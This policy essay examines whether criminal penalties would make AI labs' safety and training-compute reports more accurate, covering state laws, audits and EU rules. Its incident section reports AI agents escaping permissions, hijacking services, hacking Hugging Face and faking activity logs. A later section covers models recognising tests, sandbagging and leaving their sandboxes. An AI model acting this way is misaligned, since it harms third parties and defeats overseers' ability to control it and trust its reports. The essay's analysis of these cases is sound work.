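In 2025 critics complained mostly that labs' safety reports came late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March and published a short report on it about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August, after researchers at rival labs criticized the lack of one. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to check.

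These were omissions rather than lies, and no American law then required the reports. SB 53 now requires them. Anyone can see whether a lab has published a report by launch day, so a civil fine should be enough to enforce the requirement.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

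OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's system card, where it had said that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model lacked that ability, but also that it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

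Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

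A criminal penalty would have helped little here, whoever was right. OpenAI published its interpretation, so prosecutors would have had to prove that the people responsible did not believe it, and the unclear wording would have helped the defence. California's civil ban suits the dispute better because a regulator can ask whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable. Requiring labs to resolve such ambiguities in the framework before a launch would help more than either penalty.

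### How the July 2026 incident became public

Hugging Face was the first to disclose that AI agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a break-in that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents ran on its models.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble, according to the dates in its technical report:

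- On about May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down. Hacking evaluations resumed two days later.
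- From July 11 to 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It told Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack did not qualify as a loss of control because there were no known injuries. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but deceiving a developer is reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

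The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control even when no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

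Because the disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI decided what to release and when. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the attack involved a "pre-release" model. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that short update with the victim's detailed account. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards, according to Fortune (2026). The long technical report came after that talk.

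OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. They examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings could therefore be accurate and still leave out the facts most embarrassing to OpenAI.

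### California's lawsuit

According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its own inquiry into several developers. The state sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored testing while breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

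OpenAI said it was working on the problem and argued that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This response does not address the allegation that OpenAI described its testing inaccurately, even if other labs do face the same problem.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits misleading business practices whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A criminal case over the same assurances would be much harder, because an executive who called the testing secure in June might not have known what one internal team had seen in May. According to OpenAI, even the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

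The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published account is that its own security team discovered the activity and then contacted Hugging Face. Logs and messages should show which is right. A criminal law would work best on questions like this, where a lab must report what happened and when, and prosecutors can check its answer against records made at the time.

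### Lies, omissions and thin testing

None of these cases has yet proved that someone at a lab knowingly published a false safety result. Google, OpenAI and xAI published late or not at all, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about an unclear commitment and a substitute test, and OpenAI released the details of the July incident in stages. California's allegation comes closest to a claim of lying, but no court has decided it yet.

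This record can't show that lies are rare, because an undetected lie would not appear in it. Outsiders learned about the cases from missing documents, published wording and a victim's computers. A falsified score leaves none of these traces. Even an attack on another organization can stay out of public view for months. Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

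A criminal penalty would cover more if the law specified what a report must contain, because leaving out a required test, even one the lab had stopped early, could then be a crime. The same rules could also expose weak testing, though it would still be legal. If a lab had to report the tools, number of attempts and time used for each test, readers could see when it had allowed only one attempt.

### When a model recognizes the test

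A lab can run a careful test, report it completely and still mislead its readers, because some models recognize that they are being tested. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to cheat, deceive or escape.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this without changing its behaviour, but if it does behave better when it suspects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

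Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not. If it suspects 96 per cent of the tests, testers will see it misbehave in

0.04 × 5 = 0.2 per cent

of them. In ordinary use, where it seldom suspects anything, the rate could be close to 5 per cent, or 25 times as high. The lab that publishes 0.2 per cent has reported its result correctly. A model could also do worse on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, in which case the lab would publish a true score that was too low.

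Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but warned that the model's frequent suspicion of tests made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A less candid lab could have published the same figure without that warning and not broken a ban on false statements.

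Researchers can partly measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. A reporting law could require labs to say how often a model appeared to recognize a test and whether they tried such an experiment.

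Such a rule would have its own weakness. Testers often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers to learn whether it suspects a test. The UK institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling their visible reasoning when asked to. If a lab reported that visible suspicion had fallen from 96 to 30 per cent, neither the lab nor its readers would know whether the model had stopped recognizing tests or stopped writing about it.

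### Auditors and licensed verifiers

No American law yet provides for regular checks of labs' safety reports. Illinois will be the first state to do so when its yearly audits begin in 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor will examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's law, assess the developer's internal controls and identify any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and to send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

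Because the Act prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, an audit of compliance should include checking whether the developer's published claims are true. How thoroughly auditors will check is uncertain. An auditor who only read the framework, interviewed staff and confirmed that the required documents exist would be unlikely to catch a falsified score, but one who counted the successes in the test logs probably would.

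The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own framework. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could do well in this audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment from a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the safeguards are adequate, using tests and measures that it had proposed and the Commerce Department had approved.

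The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient, because it would tie their income to being right, as the accuracy bonus did in Gujarat. But the department would need some way to find out that a verified model was unsafe, ideally without waiting for a disaster.

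Under both Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor. Both prohibit conflicts of interest, and the bill specifically rules out any financial interest between the two companies except payment for the work. That payment is the main problem, because it gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. There are so few large developers that losing one client could cost an AI auditor much of its income, so the pressure may be even greater than in Gujarat, where auditors had thousands of possible clients.

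In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose a separate body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the labs. Some of the contributors work for organizations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might benefit from a larger audit industry, but these proposals would restrict that industry.

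They also set out four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. At the first, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which they recommend soon for the most advanced developers, auditors get more confidential information and a view of the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

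An audit in 2028 could therefore find some lies, but a clean result would not prove that a lab had told the truth. This is a good reason to make deceiving an auditor a crime. Auditors must take many of a lab's statements on trust, and the threat of prosecution would discourage individuals from lying in the statements nobody can check. Such a law would also be easier to enforce than a ban on all false public claims, because an auditor can put precise questions in writing and keep the answers.

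Audits also create new legal risks for labs. Cooley warns that an audit report may show regulators what to investigate, and advises companies to consider legal privilege before audits begin. A list of facts that no privilege covers would therefore be as useful for audit reports as for a lab's own test records.

### What researchers could learn from the new laws

Ziosi and her coauthors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Comparing the three states would produce little such evidence, because the same few companies fall under all three laws and a lab normally publishes one system card worldwide, so its claims will be equally honest in Illinois and California. Comparing reports from before and after each law took effect would also help little, because the models, the tests and the public's attention have changed so quickly.

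Comparing labs' published claims with audit findings could reveal much more. Before each audit, a researcher could list every checkable claim in a lab's reports, such as a score, a model version or a number of attempts. The auditor would then mark each claim as accurate, false, misleading or impossible to verify.

Auditors will miss some false claims, but a second team can help estimate how many. Suppose two teams independently check the same 200 claims. One finds six false claims, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's six, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of false claims. Its eight would then imply a total of

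6 × 8 ÷ 4 = 12

or 6 per cent of the claims. The estimate will be too low if some lies are hard for any auditor to find.

The direction of the errors would also be informative, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. If 11 of 12 errors made models look safer, chance would be a poor explanation. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least 11 of 12 would make models look safer only about 0.3 per cent of the time. This would still not prove lying, since staff may check an alarming score three times and a reassuring one once, and so correct only the mistakes that hurt the company.

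To measure the effect of a criminal penalty, researchers would need to compare claims that carry it with claims that don't. Congress could create that comparison by making it a crime to lie in specified parts of a federal report while leaving other published claims under civil law. Researchers could then audit both kinds of claims, starting before the law changed, to see whether accuracy improved more in the specified parts than in the same lab's other claims. With only a handful of labs, though, one company's new testing team could account for the whole difference. Labs might also move their doubtful claims to parts that carry no criminal penalty.

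A regulator could test the effect of detection more cleanly with an experiment. Each year it could randomly choose half of the areas that labs evaluate, such as hacking or biological weapons, and announce that auditors would repeat the tests in those areas. After the labs published their reports, auditors would also repeat a sample of tests from the other half, without having announced it. If the labs' claims were more accurate in the announced areas, the difference would show how much expecting a check improves those labs' honesty.

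## Would criminal penalties make reports of computing power more accurate?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks easier to report honestly than the model's dangers because it is a count. Lawmakers use it to decide which models to regulate. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models above 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk, and the provider must assess that risk and report serious incidents.

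### Who must report the figure

None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish its training compute. Neither the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) nor the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a transparency report to include it. Each developer adds up its own operations and decides whether the law applies, so a lab that wanted to escape the law could publish no report and would not need to file a false figure.

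A crime of false reporting would not cover a lab that publishes no report, because a prosecutor would have no statement to show a jury. States can already fine a large developer for failing to publish a required report. Even a lab that admits it trained one frontier model could treat its next model as below the computing power threshold and skip that model's report.

New York could partly close this gap. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new AI office decide what large developers must include in their disclosure statements. If the office asked for each model's compute, a knowingly false answer could violate the state's existing law on false filings. But only developers that accept they have crossed 10^26 have to file. To catch the others, the state would have to require developers to report compute from a lower threshold, such as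 10^25.

The EU requires developers to report more. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice that developers can choose to sign, also covers the number of parameters, amount of training data, chip-days, compute and energy. Providers must give these figures to the EU's AI Office on request. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

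### Two estimates for one model

Suppose a lab trains a language model with 500 billion parameters on 27 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is roughly

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 8.1 × 10^25

The other common method starts from the hardware. Suppose the lab ran 50,000 chips for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they averaged 40 per cent of that speed. The total is then

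50,000 × (4.32 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 8.5 × 10^25

The two results differ by about 5 per cent, although neither involves a mistake or a lie. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives the real example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed one gives 4.06 × 10^25. When outsiders have had to guess some of the inputs, the hardware and formula methods have differed by up to a factor of two.

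The state laws do not specify how to calculate computing power. A lab could get a total of 9.5 × 10^25 with the simple formula and more than 10^26 with the detailed one, and could honestly defend either figure.

### What belongs in the total

Which work a lab counts can change the total far more than which formula it uses. The table continues the example with invented figures.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | State laws | EU guidelines |
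|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 8.1 | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning | 0.1 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | Not stated | Counts |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 | Not stated | Probably excluded |
| Training a larger model to distil from | 30 | Not stated | Excluded |

The state laws expressly count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Together these total 9.2 × 10^25, still below the threshold. Counting the synthetic data as well raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

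Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. In the example, an older model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens and the lab kept the best one trillion. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lab must count the operations used to generate all 10 trillion, because it needed the full set to select the best. If it counted only the operations for the tokens it kept, the model's total would be 9.3 × 10^25, below 10^26. Industry critics asked the Commission to drop this requirement, arguing that much generated data never reaches the final training set. The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data.

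The guidelines also exempt work, such as exploratory research, that improved a model only through what the staff learned from it. An abandoned run is probably exempt if the lab started again from scratch, but its operations count if the new run began from its saved weights.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines don't count the operations that trained the larger model, although counting them would roughly quadruple the total in the example. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A company can therefore copy much of the ability of a rival's model and truthfully report that its own model is below the threshold.

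In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot know the original figure and the model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

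### Honest disputes and provable lies

California's statute does not settle whether a lab must count the computing power used for synthetic data. A lab that left it out might be misreading the law, but a criminal court would be unlikely to find that it had lied, because the lab could argue that the wording was ambiguous. The same defence would work for abandoned training runs and distillation.

The EU guidelines settle more of these questions but allow an error of 30 per cent, provided that the estimate reflects the provider's best judgement. A provider that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The margin should not protect a provider that knows a better figure, but proving that the provider lied would require finding a spreadsheet or message containing that figure.

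The inputs to the calculation leave much less room for argument. Suppose the lab in the example reported 27 trillion tokens but had really used 35 trillion. The original run would have taken 1.05 × 10^26 operations and about 65 days instead of 50. If a regulator found the 65 days on a bill, the lab could try to explain them by claiming that its chips had averaged only 31 per cent of their peak speed. That figure would also be false, and the training logs could disprove both.

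A lab that misreported its computing power would have many excuses if the law required only a total. If the law also listed the work to include and required the number of tokens, chips and days, most of the possible lies would be false statements about recorded facts.

### The Defense Production Act

The United States briefly collected compute reports under the Defense Production Act, which carries criminal penalties. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the act to gather information on advanced AI, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Companies had to report if they were training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the states later adopted. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and how the model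 performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters.

Under the Act, anyone who wilfully refuses to supply required information can receive up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. That penalty would cover a lab that withheld the information, and section 1001 would cover a lab that knowingly lied.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel developers to report. That September the department proposed a permanent rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Donald Trump revoked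 Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

The government did not publish companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell who reported or how accurately. There may also have been few finished models to report. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest 2024 models whose developer published the details, was trained with less than half the threshold amount of computing power. The episode therefore provides no evidence on whether criminal penalties make compute reports accurate.

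### Bills, chips, power and staff

When a lab rents chips, the cloud company records its usage for billing. In the example, the bill would show 50,000 chips for 50 days. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 2.1 × 10^26 operations. A claim of only 10^25 would therefore be easy to recognise as false, because it would mean the chips were about 95 per cent idle. But nobody could tell from the bill whether the lab used 8.5 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, since even the higher figure would require only 56 per cent of peak speed.

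Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could narrow the range by supplying data on network traffic and other activity. They also warn that a lab could split its training among several suppliers, and that a supplier's data are less trustworthy when the supplier has close ties to the lab. Google DeepMind, for example, trains its models on its parent company's chips. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to obtain their records.

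Chipmakers' sales records are hard for a buyer to alter. They can show that a lab owned enough chips for a large training run, but not how it used them, and they omit chips that the lab rented or bought second-hand.

Electricity meters are also usually outside a lab's control. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 50,000 chips use about 84,000 megawatt-hours in 50 days. A lab that reported half that amount would have to explain the difference. But the lab may also use the same data centre to answer customers' questions, and a meter cannot separate the electricity used for that from the electricity used for training.

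Employees know which computing jobs belonged to which model, information that the other records lack. The EU's AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, but the channel helps only if someone is willing to use it.

A regulator can also compare a lab's own figures with one another. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two methods as evidence of a violation. This cautious test should produce few false accusations, but it would miss the lab that used 1.05 × 10^26 operations and reported 8.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot expose fraud by a lab that invents a consistent set of figures.

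Finding a lie close to the threshold therefore requires someone to read the logs. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the upper end, each employee would be responsible for more than 50 models.

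### Chip smuggling cases

American prosecutors have won convictions over false paperwork in a closely related field, AI chip exports. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and exporters must declare what they are shipping and to whom. In October 2025 the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, falsifying shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China.

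In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company investigators believed was fictitious. The paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

Such cases are easier to prove than most lies about safety because the papers describe physical goods. An inspector can open the box, and bank records can reveal the real customer. A wrong description alone could be a clerical error, but swapping the labels on thousands of chips is deliberate, which helps show that the people involved knew the papers were false.

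A false compute report could leave similar evidence. The computing bill might not match the number of training days reported, and staff might have labeled part of a training run as another project to keep it out of the total. But investigators can't reliably tell from a finished model how many tokens its developer trained it on, so the case would depend on the lab's own logs. A compute law would need both to require labs to preserve those logs and to make it a crime to destroy or alter them.

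### How far compute resembles wages

Danish workers rarely hide wages, because their employers have already reported them. Similarly, when a lab rents chips from an independent cloud company, that company records the number of chips and days for its own purposes. Outsiders can therefore see the total, but the lab decides how much of it to assign to each model, much as a self-employed person decides which expenses belong to the business. A lab that owns its data centres controls even more of the evidence.

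Regulators could check a lab's compute report against its suppliers' bills, somewhat as tax authorities check reported wages against employers' records, but no supplier keeps a record of a model's dangers. Criminal penalties are therefore more likely to improve compute reports than risk reports, if the law defines what counts toward the total and regulators can obtain the bills. The penalties would mostly deter large understatements, since small ones would be hard to distinguish from honest estimates.

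The FRONTIER Act would also use financial thresholds, which outsiders can check more easily than computing power. To count as a large developer under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Auditors already examine these figures, and suppliers have matching invoices. But the bill applies the thresholds only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, so a lab that hid its compute would escape them too.
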